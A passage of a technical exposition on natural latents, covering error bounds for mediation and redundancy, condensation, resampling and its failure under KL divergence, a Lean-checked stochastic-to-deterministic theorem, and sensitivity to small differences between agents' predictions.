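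The median is redundant but a poor mediator, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits and a yes-or-no variable can account for at most one of them. A more detailed summary isn't always better, as Wentworth and Lorell show with the exact frequencies of a die's faces. The same problem arises if Carol uses the exact number of heads in both batches together. Anyone who knows this total and the number of heads in one batch can find the number in the other by subtraction. Given the total, the batches therefore share about 5 bits, more than the 3.9 they share without it. Either batch alone also leaves about 6 bits of uncertainty about the total. The bias and the observed frequency are nearly equal as numbers, but the last digits of the frequency depend on how particular flips happened to land.

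### Why many observables weaken the bound

If each flip is a separate observable, redundancy fails badly, because one flip gives very little information about the coin. For many observables, Wentworth and Lorell therefore also use a weaker condition, which requires only that the remaining observables determine the latent when any one is left out. Their error bound then grows with the number of observables, because the proof adds them one at a time and each may introduce an error. If n observables are exactly independent given Λ, and any n − 1 of them leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ nε.

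For the 2,000 flips, let Λ′ be whether the coin favours heads. Any 1,999 of the flips leave 0.029 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The bound is 2,000 times as large, or 58 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no latent. If we group the flips into two batches of a thousand, each batch leaves 0.041 bits, and the bound is 0.082 bits. Halving the data raises each error by a factor of only 1.4, while the number of errors falls from 2,000 to two. Grouping also can't increase the mediation error, since it no longer requires independence within each group.

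Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping for this reason, though it doesn't always help. Any nineteen of the plate's twenty sensors leave only 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the state, so the ungrouped bound is 0.0004 bits. Two groups of ten give a larger bound, 0.0054 bits, because each further sensor removes a large share of the remaining uncertainty about a yes-or-no state, so ten sensors leave much more of it than nineteen. Uncertainty about whether a coin is slightly biased shrinks much more slowly with each flip.

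### A bound on every pair

Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same two observables, each with errors of at most ε_med and ε_red. The theorem then applies in both directions, so each latent takes at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits to specify given the other. Their variation of information is therefore at most 2ε_med + 4ε_red.

This bound does not depend on k, the number of steps. If a thousand modellers each find a natural latent with these errors, any two of their latents satisfy the bound, whether or not a chain of small changes connects them. The observables serve the same purpose as the fixed reference latent described earlier. Each modeller checks a latent against X1 and X2 and doesn't need to see anyone else's.

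The conditions also limit the length of the two problematic chains described earlier. In one, each modeller appended a coin with an entropy of 0.05 bits to the state of the plate. No sensor gives any information about the coins, so each coin adds its full 0.05 bits to the redundancy error. After twenty coins that error is at least one bit, and the latent would have failed any strict test well before then.

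In the other chain, the threshold for "hot" moved from T(0.50) to T(0.90). Suppose two perfect thermometers both report which hundredth of its range the quantity U falls in. Either thermometer determines both latents exactly, so both latents satisfy the redundancy condition. But T(0.50) leaves 5.6 bits of the shared reading unexplained and T(0.90) leaves 6.2, so neither satisfies the mediation condition with a small ε_med. The natural latent here is the hundredth that U falls in.

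The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose two instruments record the state of the plate, A, without error. They also record some of six rare events, which are independent of each other and of the plate and have an entropy of 0.01 bits each. Both instruments record V and V′, only the first records U1 and U1′, and only the second records U2 and U2′. One modeller uses the latent (A, V, U1, U2) and another uses (A, V′, U1′, U2′).

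Each latent leaves one shared event unexplained, which gives a mediation error of 0.01 bits. Each also contains one event that the first instrument misses and one that the second misses, so the redundancy error is also 0.01 bits. Getting from either latent to the other requires specifying three new events, which takes 0.03 bits, so the variation of information is 0.06 bits. Both figures equal the bound.

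At a tolerance of 0.03 bits, all natural latents with these errors count as the same, so the relation is transitive on them and gives a single class. At a smaller tolerance, transitivity can fail. For example, the latents (A, V), (A, V, U1) and (A, V, U1, U2) all satisfy both conditions with errors of at most 0.01. Each is 0.01 bits from the next, and the first and last are 0.02 bits apart, so transitivity fails at a tolerance of 0.015. The theorem limits how far apart natural latents can be, but they can still vary continuously within that limit.

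A narrow region is informative only if the errors are small compared with the information the observables share. Once ε_med reaches I(X1;X2), a constant satisfies both conditions. For the plate with two single sensors, the state has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits and a constant has a mediation error of 0.32 bits. A test loose enough to admit both allows two latents to differ by 1.26 bits, which is no constraint because the state has only one bit of entropy.

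### Why exact natural latents are rare

An exactly redundant latent is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, so the two functions must always agree. This agreement is a deterministic constraint on the observables. If the latent also mediates, X1 and X2 are independent given the functions' shared value. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent exists exactly when the observables are independent given the value of such a constraint. For example, two sensors could each record the same quantity without error, alongside their own independent noise.

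Real sensors sometimes err, so every combination of readings is possible. Only a constant is then exactly redundant, as with the meet of the plate and its sensor. A constant mediates between observables only if they are independent. So, as Wentworth and Lorell note, when no combination has probability zero, exact natural latents exist only for independent observables.

Information theorists studied the two conditions separately in the 1970s. Gács and Körner (1973) asked how much entropy a variable can have if each observable determines it exactly. The maximum is the entropy of the meet in Shannon's lattice. Wyner (1975) asked how little information about the observables an exact mediator can carry. The observables' mutual information always lies between these two quantities.

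For the plate's two sensors, Gács and Körner's common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.32 bits, and Wyner's common information is 0.74 bits. The state of the plate also carries 0.74 bits about the two readings, so no exact mediator can carry less, but this is still more than twice the information that the readings share. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal.

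### How small the errors can be

An identity connects the two kinds of error. Let r₁ = I(Λ;X2|X1) be what the second observable adds about the latent once the first is known, and let r₂ be the same with the observables exchanged. Expanding I(Λ,X1;X2) in two different orders and rearranging gives

r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The redundancy error H(Λ|X1) is at least r₁, because learning X2 can't remove more uncertainty about Λ than remains once X1 is known. Similarly, H(Λ|X2) is at least r₂. If mediation is exact, the last term is zero and the first is at least Wyner's common information. For the plate's two sensors, r₁ and r₂ therefore add up to at least 0.42 bits, so every exact mediator has at least one redundancy error of 0.21 bits or more.

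More data may not reduce r₁ if the shared quantity is continuous. For example, the bias of a coin mediates exactly between two long batches of flips. Adding the second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate. Halving the variance of a bell curve removes half a bit of entropy, so r₁ is close to half a bit whether a batch has a thousand flips or a million.

Rounding the bias makes the latent easier to recover but makes mediation worse. If Λ records only which tenth of its range the bias falls in, it has 3.3 bits of entropy. Two batches of 1,000 flips share 3.9 bits, so the mediation error is at least 0.6 bits. With 100,000 flips in each batch, they share 7.2 bits and the error is at least 3.9 bits. The error grows because longer batches both give information about further digits of the bias, which the rounded latent omits.

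The best compromise has an exact formula when the observables are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Suppose a latent leaves them with a remaining correlation of c, between 0 and ρ. The mediation error is then −½ log₂(1 − c²). Sula and Gastpar found the least information that a latent with a given mediation error can carry about Gaussian observables. Putting their result into the identity shows that the larger of r₁ and r₂ is at least

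½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + c)),

and that some Gaussian latent attains this. With c = 0 and ρ close to 1, this is again half a bit. The two errors balance when c = ρ/(1 + ρ). At a correlation of 0.99, the observables share 2.83 bits, and both errors are then 0.205 bits. As ρ approaches 1, the balanced error rises towards 0.21 bits. It drops to zero only when the observables are identical.

For two such measurements, the theorem's bound is at least about 0.6 bits in each direction, whatever latents are chosen. This is small compared with the shared information if the measurements are precise, but a tolerance of 0.08 bits cannot be met.

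Discrete quantities can have much smaller errors. With ten sensors in each group, the state of the plate has errors of 0 and 0.0027 bits, and adding sensors makes the second error arbitrarily small. The plate is either hot or cold, so enough data settles which and leaves nothing more to learn about its state. The Gács–Körner common information of these groups is still zero, however many sensors they have.

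Errors can also be small because the observables have little in common. Two single flips of the coin with unknown bias share only 0.08 bits, so a constant meets both conditions to within 0.08 bits even though it carries no information about the flips. Wentworth and Lorell say that no natural latent exists here to a good approximation, because two flips are too few to identify the bias that connects them. An error in bits is therefore best judged as a fraction of I(X1;X2).

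### Several latents at once

A natural latent is a single variable that must account for everything the observables share. With three or more observables, some information may be common to all of them and some to only two. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for each set of observables. The online post *Condensation* explains the theory using the example of an information desk, where a clerk must fetch every notebook whose tags match any of a visitor's questions. A good set of notebooks keeps the fetched text as short as possible.

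In the probabilistic version, the questions are observables, the notebooks are latents, and a latent's tags list the observables it helps to reconstruct. The latents tagged with an observable must together determine it. The score of a set of observables is the sum of the entropies of all latents tagged with at least one of them, where each entropy is conditional on the latents that have all of that latent's tags and at least one other. This score is always at least the joint entropy of the observables in the set. A condensation is perfect when the two are equal for every set.

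Suppose two instruments both record the state of the plate exactly, and each also records its own fair coin, F1 or F2. If each full record is stored in a separate latent, describing both instruments takes 4 bits, though their joint entropy is only 3 bits. If the plate's state, A, is instead stored once and tagged with both instruments, and each coin is stored separately and tagged with its own instrument, describing both instruments takes 3 bits and describing either one takes 2. These equal the corresponding entropies, so this condensation is perfect.

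A second modeller also gives A both tags, but replaces F1 with a latent M that records whether the coin "matches" the plate (heads with hot, or tails with cold). M still takes one bit to specify given A, and A and M together determine F1, so the second condensation is also perfect. But M is independent of F1, so the two modellers' latents tagged with only the first instrument are as far from isomorphic as they could be.

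Eisenstat's theorem allows for this. Given two perfect condensations of the same observables, each latent in one is a function of the latents in the other whose tags include all of its own. Here (A, F1) and (A, M) determine each other, even though F1 and M do not. Only the latent with every tag has to match on its own, since no latent has more tags. The theorem guarantees less than a one-to-one match between latents, and *Condensation* gives only the general idea when it describes the latents of efficient condensations as approximately isomorphic.

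With two observables, the theory reduces to natural latents. If no score exceeds the joint entropy by more than ε, the latent with both tags has mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε. So two modellers' versions of this latent are within 3ε of each other in each direction, by the same theorem as before. Conversely, a natural latent and the two observables form a condensation whose scores exceed the joint entropy by at most ε_med + ε_red.

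With more observables, information may leak between latents with similar tags, so recovering one modeller's latent can require a somewhat larger collection of the other's latents. The error in Eisenstat's general bound also depends on how many latents there are to separate, because it includes a term for each failure of conditional independence that arises in the argument.

Good condensations, like good natural latents, don't always exist. *Condensation* traces this to the fact that the information common to three variables, as usually calculated, can be negative. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin tosses, and let X3 record whether they agree. Any two of the three are independent, so a perfect condensation can't contain an informative latent with two or more tags. Each observable then needs its own one-bit latent, and a question about all three takes 3 bits instead of 2. Sharing information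 between latents only moves the excess to other questions. For any choice of latents, the excess bits for the three single-variable questions and the question about all three total at least one, so at least one of these questions takes at least a quarter of a bit too much.

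## Do errors stay bounded when constructions are chained?

The bound on how far two natural latents can differ holds only if each observable nearly determines both of them. The stochastic form of redundancy is a weaker condition, so a latent that satisfies only that form must be converted before the bound applies. The natural way to convert it is to apply several approximate constructions in turn. The errors in that chain proved much harder to control than those in the mediator theorem.

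### Latents that contain noise

A latent Λ is a stochastic natural latent over X1 and X2 when three quantities are small:

- ε₁ = I(Λ;X2|X1), which is what the second observable adds about Λ once the first is known
- ε₂ = I(Λ;X1|X2), which is the same with the observables exchanged
- ε_med = I(X1;X2|Λ), the mediation error

The deterministic form replaces ε₁ and ε₂ with H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), which are at least as large. In the example of the plate with two groups of ten sensors, the latent could be the plate's state together with a fair coin flip. The coin is independent of the readings, so ε₁ and ε₂ stay at 0.0027 bits, but H(Λ|X1) rises from 0.0027 to 1.0027 bits. If another modeller attaches a different coin, both latents are still very good stochastic natural latents, but each leaves one bit of the other undetermined.

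Therefore, only deterministic natural latents are unique up to approximate isomorphism. Wentworth and Lorell based an earlier version of their paper on stochastic latents, but rewrote it because every guarantee needed an awkward caveat.

However, stochastic latents are easier to find in data. If each of three measured variables mediates between the other two, then any one of them is a stochastic natural latent over the other two. It would be useful to know that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof and published their own four months later, in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

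The claim is easy to prove when all three errors are zero. For any two readings x1 and x2 that can occur together, exact redundancy means that P(Λ|x1) and P(Λ|x2) both equal P(Λ|x1,x2). If x2 can also occur with another reading x1′, then P(Λ|x1′) is the same distribution. We can therefore group the readings into blocks by linking those that can occur together, and the distribution of Λ is constant within a block. Either observable determines the block. Once the block is known, Λ gives no further information about the readings, so the block accounts for all the dependence between the two observables. The block's label is therefore a deterministic natural latent, and Λ is that label plus noise.

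This proof follows chains of links, and it fails in the same way as single-linkage clustering. If P(Λ|x1) and P(Λ|x2) are only nearly equal, small differences between the distributions can add up along a chain. With real sensors, every combination of readings is also possible, which puts all the readings in one block.

### Resampling

Wentworth and Lorell therefore used a different construction, called resampling. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* had already used the idea to compute approximate natural latents, for instance for a normal distribution. The version needed here has three steps:

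1. Take the joint distribution P of X1, X2 and Λ.
2. Work out P(Λ|X1), the distribution of the latent given the first observable alone.
3. Discard Λ and draw a new latent Γ from that distribution.

Given X1, the second observable has no influence on Γ, so the first redundancy error is now exactly zero. We still need to determine whether the other two errors have changed, and by how much.

For the plate's two single sensors, each right 90% of the time, the state has a mediation error of zero and two redundancy errors of 0.21 bits each. Resampling the state from the first sensor means copying that sensor's reading and reversing the copy 10% of the time. This lowers the first redundancy error to zero, but raises the second from 0.21 to 0.33 bits and the mediation error from zero to 0.12 bits.

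Intuitively, drawing Λ afresh from either X1 or X2 should always add only limited error, because Λ contains almost no information about the observables that X1 and X2 don't both provide. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* tried to prove this in August 2025, and stated that if both redundancy errors start at ε or less, neither exceeds 9ε after resampling.

The rest of the argument needed the resampled latent as its starting point. It looked for a latent in which no error can be reduced without increasing another. If one redundancy condition is exact in such a latent, any two latent values that can occur with the same reading of the observable give the same predictions, so they can be merged without increasing any error. After all such mergers, each reading is compatible with only one latent value, so the latent is a function of the observable it was drawn from. One of its conditional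 entropies is then zero and the other equals its stochastic redundancy error, so the latent is deterministic with no further increase in error.

### The factor of nine

The 9 comes from geometry. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length one, and the straight-line distance between two such vectors is the Hellinger distance, here without its usual scaling factor. When the ratio of two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome, their KL divergence in nats is about twice the squared Hellinger distance.

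After resampling, the second redundancy error compares P(Λ|X1), from which Γ was drawn, with the distribution of Γ given only X2. We can get from the first to the second in three steps, going from P(Λ|X1) to P(Λ|X1,X2), then to P(Λ|X2), and finally to the distribution of Γ given X2. Up to a common factor, the squared distance of each step is at most ε, so the total distance is at most 3√ε and its square is at most 9ε.

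To use this approximation, the proof first made all the errors tiny. It kept Λ with a small probability and otherwise replaced it with a blank, independently of everything else. This multiplies every error by the same factor, both before and after resampling, so a bound that holds for arbitrarily small errors would hold for all errors.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof to try to improve the bound. They recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they took about twenty hours to find a fatal flaw, and several more days to be sure of it. The flaw is that inserting blanks makes the probabilities small but doesn't change their ratios, so the approximation doesn't improve. If one distribution gives an outcome a hundred times the probability that the other gives it, the outcome's true KL divergence approaches 2.2 times the approximate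 value as the outcome gets rarer. For a ratio of a million, the factor is 6.4, and it grows without limit as the ratio increases.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small Hellinger distance, so the proof could convert its KL bounds into Hellinger bounds. It could not convert the resulting bounds back, because a small Hellinger distance doesn't guarantee a comparably small KL divergence.

Gillen and Harwood also found a counterexample to the theorem itself. In a distribution with nearly all its probability on a single outcome, resampling multiplied the larger redundancy error by more than 10. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches but had taken them for rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood, who also had occasional rounding errors, used arbitrary-precision software. With Lorell's help, they soon found a family of distributions in which resampling can multiply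 that error by an arbitrarily large factor. According to updates posted under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The flaw doesn't affect the mediator theorem, whose proof doesn't use resampling.

### A fault that only one detector notices

A small example shows the same failure. Suppose one fault detector goes off on one morning in ten thousand, and a second goes off on nine tenths of those mornings and never on any other. When the second detector goes off, someone makes a logbook entry with probability 0.1. Let Λ be whether there is an entry.

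Once the second detector's state is known, the first adds no information about the entry, so ε₂ is zero. The second adds a little when only the first is known, so ε₁ is 1.4 millionths of a bit. Resampling from the first detector means making an entry with probability 0.09 whenever it goes off. The second redundancy error then becomes 15 millionths of a bit, or 10.4 times ε₁, which exceeds the supposed limit of 9. If the fault occurs on only one morning in a million, the factor rises to 14.6, and each further tenfold drop in frequency adds about 2.1 to it.

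The mornings responsible are those when only the first detector goes off. Originally, there is never an entry on such a morning. Someone who predicts from the first detector wrongly gives an entry a 9% chance, but this adds only 0.14 bits of surprise on these rare mornings. After resampling, there are sometimes entries on these mornings. Someone who sees only that the second detector is silent puts the odds of an entry at about one in a million, so each entry adds about 17 bits of surprise.

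KL divergence averages over the distribution in its first argument. When the original distribution is first, predicting impossible entries adds little to the divergence. Resampling puts the new distribution first, which can give weight to outcomes that had none. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which would have kept the total divergence small because each of the three steps has a small divergence.

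The logbook doesn't refute the larger conjecture. It mediates poorly, with an error of 0.0012 bits, and copying the second detector gives a deterministic latent whose errors total only 0.00005 bits.

### What can be chained in KL divergence

Wentworth and Lorell next conjectured that if a distribution nearly fits each of two diagrams, one can force it to fit the first and then force the result to fit the second, with a total error of at most a fixed multiple of the two original errors combined. Lorell soon refuted this for diagrams in general by a numerical search. It is true for the two redundancy diagrams, where the total error is at most the sum of the two original errors.

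Let Q be the distribution in which Λ depends only on X1, as after resampling. Let S be the one in which it depends only on X2, and let R be the result of forcing both in turn, so that Λ depends on X2 in the way that Q predicts. All three keep the distribution of the observables. The result is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S) = ε₁ + ε₂.

The proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* has two parts. First, D(P‖R) equals D(P‖S) + D(S‖R), because S and R both make Λ depend on X2 alone, and S uses P's conditional probabilities. Second, S and R are averages, over the same values of X1, of the distributions that P and Q give to Λ. Averaging can't increase the divergence between them, so D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q).

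The conversion needs something slightly different, because after resampling the latent's distribution is Q and its second redundancy error is D(Q‖R). In the logbook example, D(P‖R) is 1.4 millionths of a bit and D(Q‖R) is 15 millionths. The rules behind the mediator theorem avoid this problem because they measure every diagram's error against the same true distribution. Resampling replaces that distribution with an approximation, and KL divergence gives no bound on how much this changes the error.

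### Jensen–Shannon distance

Lorell repaired the resampling step at the end of October 2025 by changing how he measured errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions U and V with their equal mixture M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U,V) = ½D(U‖M) + ½D(V‖M).

JS(U,V) is symmetric, and it never exceeds one bit because M gives every outcome at least half the probability that U or V gives it. If a fair coin toss decides whether to draw one sample from U or from V, JS(U,V) is the information that the sample gives about the toss. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is a metric.

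If we now let ε₁ = JS(P,Q) and ε₂ = JS(P,S), the three moves from Q to R give

√JS(Q,R) ≤ √JS(Q,P) + √JS(P,S) + √JS(S,R).

The first two terms are √ε₁ and √ε₂. The third is at most √ε₁ by the same averaging argument as before. Squaring both sides shows that the second redundancy error after resampling is at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

When ε₁ = ε₂ = ε, this bound is 9ε, the same bound that failed for KL divergence. For example, if both redundancy errors are 0.01 bits, the second is at most 0.09 bits afterwards. The same reasoning limits the new mediation error to (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². A simpler but looser bound on every new error is five times the sum of the original three.

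In the logbook example, ε₂ is zero, so the bound is 4ε₁. The actual error after resampling is 1.9 times ε₁, whether the fault occurs on one morning in a thousand or one in a million.

Over a chain of steps, the error limit grows faster for Jensen–Shannon divergence than for conditional entropy. Conditional entropies add directly, so k steps with errors of ε each can lead to an error of up to kε. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square roots add, so the error can be up to k²ε. For ten steps of 0.01 bits each, the limit is 0.1 bits for conditional entropy and 1 bit for Jensen–Shannon divergence. Since the divergence can't exceed 1 bit in any case, that limit is no restriction.

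Even with the repair, a small resampling error does not guarantee approximate isomorphism, which depends on conditional entropies. Suppose an observable determines a latent on 99% of mornings and leaves 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely values on the rest. The latent's conditional entropy given the observable is 1 bit. If we replace KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence in the two-copy test described at the start, the result is at most 0.01 bits, so it barely reflects the missing information. Lorell was undecided about whether to use Jensen–Shannon divergence throughout the theory.

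### Models built to compose

Rischel and Weichwald (2021) had already encountered this problem in causal modelling and chosen the same measure. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, they require that when a model is simplified step by step, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps. They give an example in which KL divergence violates this requirement.

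Rischel and Weichwald's example is a room with two air conditioners, each with a hundred settings. The first simplified model ignores the second air conditioner, and a further simplification ignores the first one too. When both are set to 100, the KL divergence between the models' temperature predictions is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. These add up to 0.61, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52. The original model gives a 39% probability that the temperature is above the lowest of its hundred possible values, while the final model gives 0.01%. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the divergence at each step can be arbitrarily small while the divergence between the original and final models is arbitrarily large.

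In Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole chain has an error of 0.37. Each step's error is the worst disagreement over all interventions that the simpler model allows. To test an intervention, one translates it into the detailed model, runs that model, translates the outcome back, and compares it with the simpler model's prediction. The proof that the chain's error is at most the sum of the steps' errors needs the triangle inequality and a guarantee that feeding two distributions through the same process never moves them further apart. Some metrics lack this guarantee. The Wasserstein distance, for example, can grow if the process maps nearby values to distant ones, so anyone using it has to exclude such processes.

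The additive bound also lets someone who has tested one model against reality bound the error of every simplification derived from it without testing each one. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the same error measure and also takes the worst case over interventions.

It would be wrong to conclude that KL errors never add. Perrone (2022), in *Markov Categories and Entropy*, describes systems made of noisy components, each of which turns an input into a random output. Suppose f feeds into g, and someone replaces them with f′ and g′. If the divergence between two components is the largest that any input produces, then

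D(g after f ‖ g′ after f′) ≤ D(f‖f′) + D(g‖g′).

KL divergence and total variation distance both satisfy this inequality, which also holds for components that run in parallel. The error of a system built from approximate components is therefore at most the sum of the components' errors, however many there are.

Perrone calls this a "horizontal" inequality and the ordinary triangle inequality a "vertical" one. The horizontal inequality applies when each component in a processing chain is replaced once. The vertical inequality applies when the same component is replaced repeatedly, as when f′ replaces f and f″ then replaces f′. The air conditioner example is vertical because the room's model is replaced twice, and the comparison of Q with R is also vertical. A modeller who uses KL divergence can build long chains of components but should compare every revision of a component with the original.

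### A theorem with a very large constant

None of this settled whether a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, with errors measured in the usual way, but Gillen and Harwood found encouraging numerical evidence. They searched for distributions where the best deterministic latent has a much larger total error than the best stochastic one. With two yes-or-no observables, the deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic error. When each observable could take three values, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79.

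Allowing noise does lower the error somewhat. If each of the plate's two sensors is right 94% of the time, the state of the plate has a summed stochastic error of 0.36 bits. The best function of the readings is a constant, and its summed error is 0.49 bits, 1.36 times as much.

A constant latent's only error is the mutual information I(X1;X2). A copy of one observable mediates exactly but leaves an error of H(X1|X2) or H(X2|X1). The best deterministic total is therefore at most the smallest of these three numbers. Gillen and Harwood hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum. A reader pointed out that this bound fails when two strings of 2k random bits agree in the first half and are independent in the second. The shared half is then a natural latent with no error, but all three numbers are k bits.

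In August 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that a single constant C works for all observables with finitely many values. For any such pair, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C(ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂),

where the right-hand side may use any latent at all, with the errors again measured in KL divergence. Someone who had independently written a formal version of the conjecture then confirmed that the proof also establishes that version.

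The first value of C was 1771. Others, also working with AI models, lowered it to 698 and later to 96. The current lower bound is about 1.948. This is higher than the ratio of about 1.84 that recurred in Lorell's numerical tests, so the earlier searches had not found the worst distributions.

Whether the theorem is useful depends on the size of its constant, C. For the plate with two groups of ten sensors, the state with a coin attached has a summed stochastic error of 0.0054 bits. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 9.6 bits if C = 1771, or 3.8 bits if C = 698. Neither bound is informative, because a constant latent already achieves 0.99 bits. With C = 96 the bound is 0.52 bits, which no constant latent can meet. The state without the coin has a total error of 0.0054 bits, far below all three bounds.

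Measuring total error as a sum makes the resulting latents easy to compare. By the mediator theorem, H(Γ′|Γ) is at most the mediation error of Γ plus the two redundancy errors of Γ′. Adding the corresponding bound for H(Γ|Γ′) counts each error once, so the variation of information between two deterministic natural latents is at most the sum of their total errors. For the twenty sensors, any two latents that meet the limit of 0.52 bits are within 1.04 bits of each other. If C could be lowered to 2, this would shrink to about 0.02 bits. The mediator theorem also shows that the original stochastic latent nearly determines Γ, with an error of at most C + 1 times the stochastic latent's total error, so the conversion discards noise and adds little new information.

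The theorem now has a version for any number of observables, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and also checked in Lean. It covers latents that can be recovered from any single observable, latents that can be recovered only from all but one of the observables together, and every case in between. Its constant depends on the number of observables.

Nobody has yet extracted a readable argument from the first proof, which Lorell considered unfit to write out in prose. He hopes that a proof with a constant close to the true one will be simpler and, ideally, show how to construct Γ.

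### Why the errors must be added together

A counterexample from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 disproves a stronger version of the theorem, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy error may grow by a constant factor.

The plate's two original sensors share 0.32 bits, and each reading takes 0.68 bits to specify given the other. Let an independent coin flip determine whether the latent V shows the first reading, with probability λ, or a blank. A blank accounts for none of the shared information, so V's mediation error is (1 − λ) × 0.32 bits. Its redundancy errors add up to λ × 0.68 bits. With λ = 0.01, these are 0.317 and 0.007 bits.

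A constant has a mediation error of 0.320 bits, slightly more than V's, so the stronger version excludes it. We can arrange the four possible pairs of readings in a ring so that neighbours share one reading. Any function of the readings that isn't constant must change at least twice around the ring. At each change, the shared reading alone leaves the function's value uncertain, which adds 0.34 bits to the redundancy errors. The smallest total redundancy error of any permitted function is therefore 0.68 bits, a hundred times V's. With λ = 0.001 it is a thousand times V's, so no constant factor is enough.

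A stochastic latent can copy the sensor on a random subset of mornings and stay constant on the others, which allows any compromise between the two. A function of the readings can't randomize, so it must be one or the other. This isn't a problem for the theorem about sums, because the constant's total of 0.320 bits is already below V's total of 0.324 bits.

The obstacle in this example disappears if the deterministic latent's mediation error may exceed V's by even 0.01 bits. The constant then qualifies whenever λ is at most about 0.03. For larger λ, the lowest-cost function has a cost at most about 32 times V's.

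## What happens when the two agents' predictions also differ slightly?

The mediator theorem guarantees that any two natural latents are close, but only if both models give the observables exactly the same distribution, which separately trained models hardly ever do. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that even a small difference in predictions can add a million bits to the bound.

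### A channel that may be broken

Suppose a channel transmits a record of a million bits. X1 is the record sent, with all records equally likely, and X2 is the record received. If the channel works, X2 equals X1. If it is broken, X2 is noise independent of X1. Let P0 be the joint distribution of X1 and X2 when the channel works, and Q0 their joint distribution when it is broken.

An optimist is nearly certain that the channel works, and gives a probability of only w = 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁵) to its being broken. A pessimist believes the reverse. Their predictions are the mixtures

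P = (1 − w)P0 + wQ0 and Q = wP0 + (1 − w)Q0.

The optimist expects matching records. Each matching pair is 2⁵⁰ times as likely under P as under Q, so D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. The pessimist expects records that don't match, and each such pair is 2⁵⁰ times as likely under Q as under P, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

The optimist uses X1 as the latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 determines it unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits are missing. The redundancy error is therefore about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. The pessimist uses a constant, which has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is the information the records share under Q, which is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are natural by any practical standard, even though the optimist's contains a million bits and the pessimist's contains none.

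The gap between the latents can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the agents' predictions, because a very improbable event can carry many bits. The naturality errors are negligible because they include those bits only in proportion to the event's probability. The divergence stays moderate because it depends only on the logarithm of that probability. If the event has probability 2⁻ᴹ and its records are N bits long, the naturality errors are about N/2ᴹ and the divergence is about M bits. Ten more bits of divergence therefore allow records about a thousand times as long with the same errors.

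### Near under one distribution, far under another

A latent B would suit both agents if it equals the record when X1 and X2 match and is blank otherwise. B has practically no mediation error under either distribution. Its redundancy error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits under both, because the only uncertainty about B given a single record is whether the channel works.

Under P, X1 and B determine each other to within about a billionth of a bit. Under Q, the same is true of B and the constant. But X1 and the constant are a million bits apart under both distributions. The one-sided triangle inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when all three conditional entropies come from the same distribution.

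A chain of agents can also connect the optimist to the pessimist. Each agent doubles the previous one's probability that the channel is broken until it reaches one half, and after that each halves the probability that the channel works. This takes 98 steps, and the KL divergence between neighbours never exceeds 0.21 bits in either direction. The 98 divergences from each agent to the next add up to 0.68 bits, although the divergence between the ends is 50 bits. With smaller steps the total approaches zero, because the KL divergence between similar distributions shrinks with the square of their difference. However strictly we limit the divergence between neighbours, the agents at the ends can still have latents a million bits apart. If every agent in the chain used B, they would all mean the same thing by each of its values and disagree only about how often it is blank.

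### Other measures of closeness

One reply is that P and Q were never close, because they put nearly all their probability on different pairs of records. Their total variation distance is almost 1, the maximum. Wentworth and Lorell considered changing the measure for this reason, but wanted to keep KL divergence because they hope to connect the theory with thermodynamics.

Total variation rules out this example but not others like it. Suppose a third agent gives the channel a 1% chance of working. Its predictions are within 1% of the pessimist's in total variation, the KL divergences in the two directions are 0.01 and 0.42 bits, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is below 0.01 bits. For the third agent, a constant leaves about 10,000 bits of shared information unexplained, while B has errors of at most 0.08 bits. The pessimist's and the third agent's latents therefore differ by about 10,000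 bits, even though their predictions are close by all three measures.

Under the third agent's distribution, B has about 10,000 bits of entropy, but guessing that B is blank is still right 99% of the time, which is consistent with Fano's inequality. If we count mistakes instead of bits, a small total variation distance is enough to keep a translation reliable, because changing the distribution by 1% in that distance raises the failure rate of any fixed translation rule by at most one percentage point.

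### Resampling every observable

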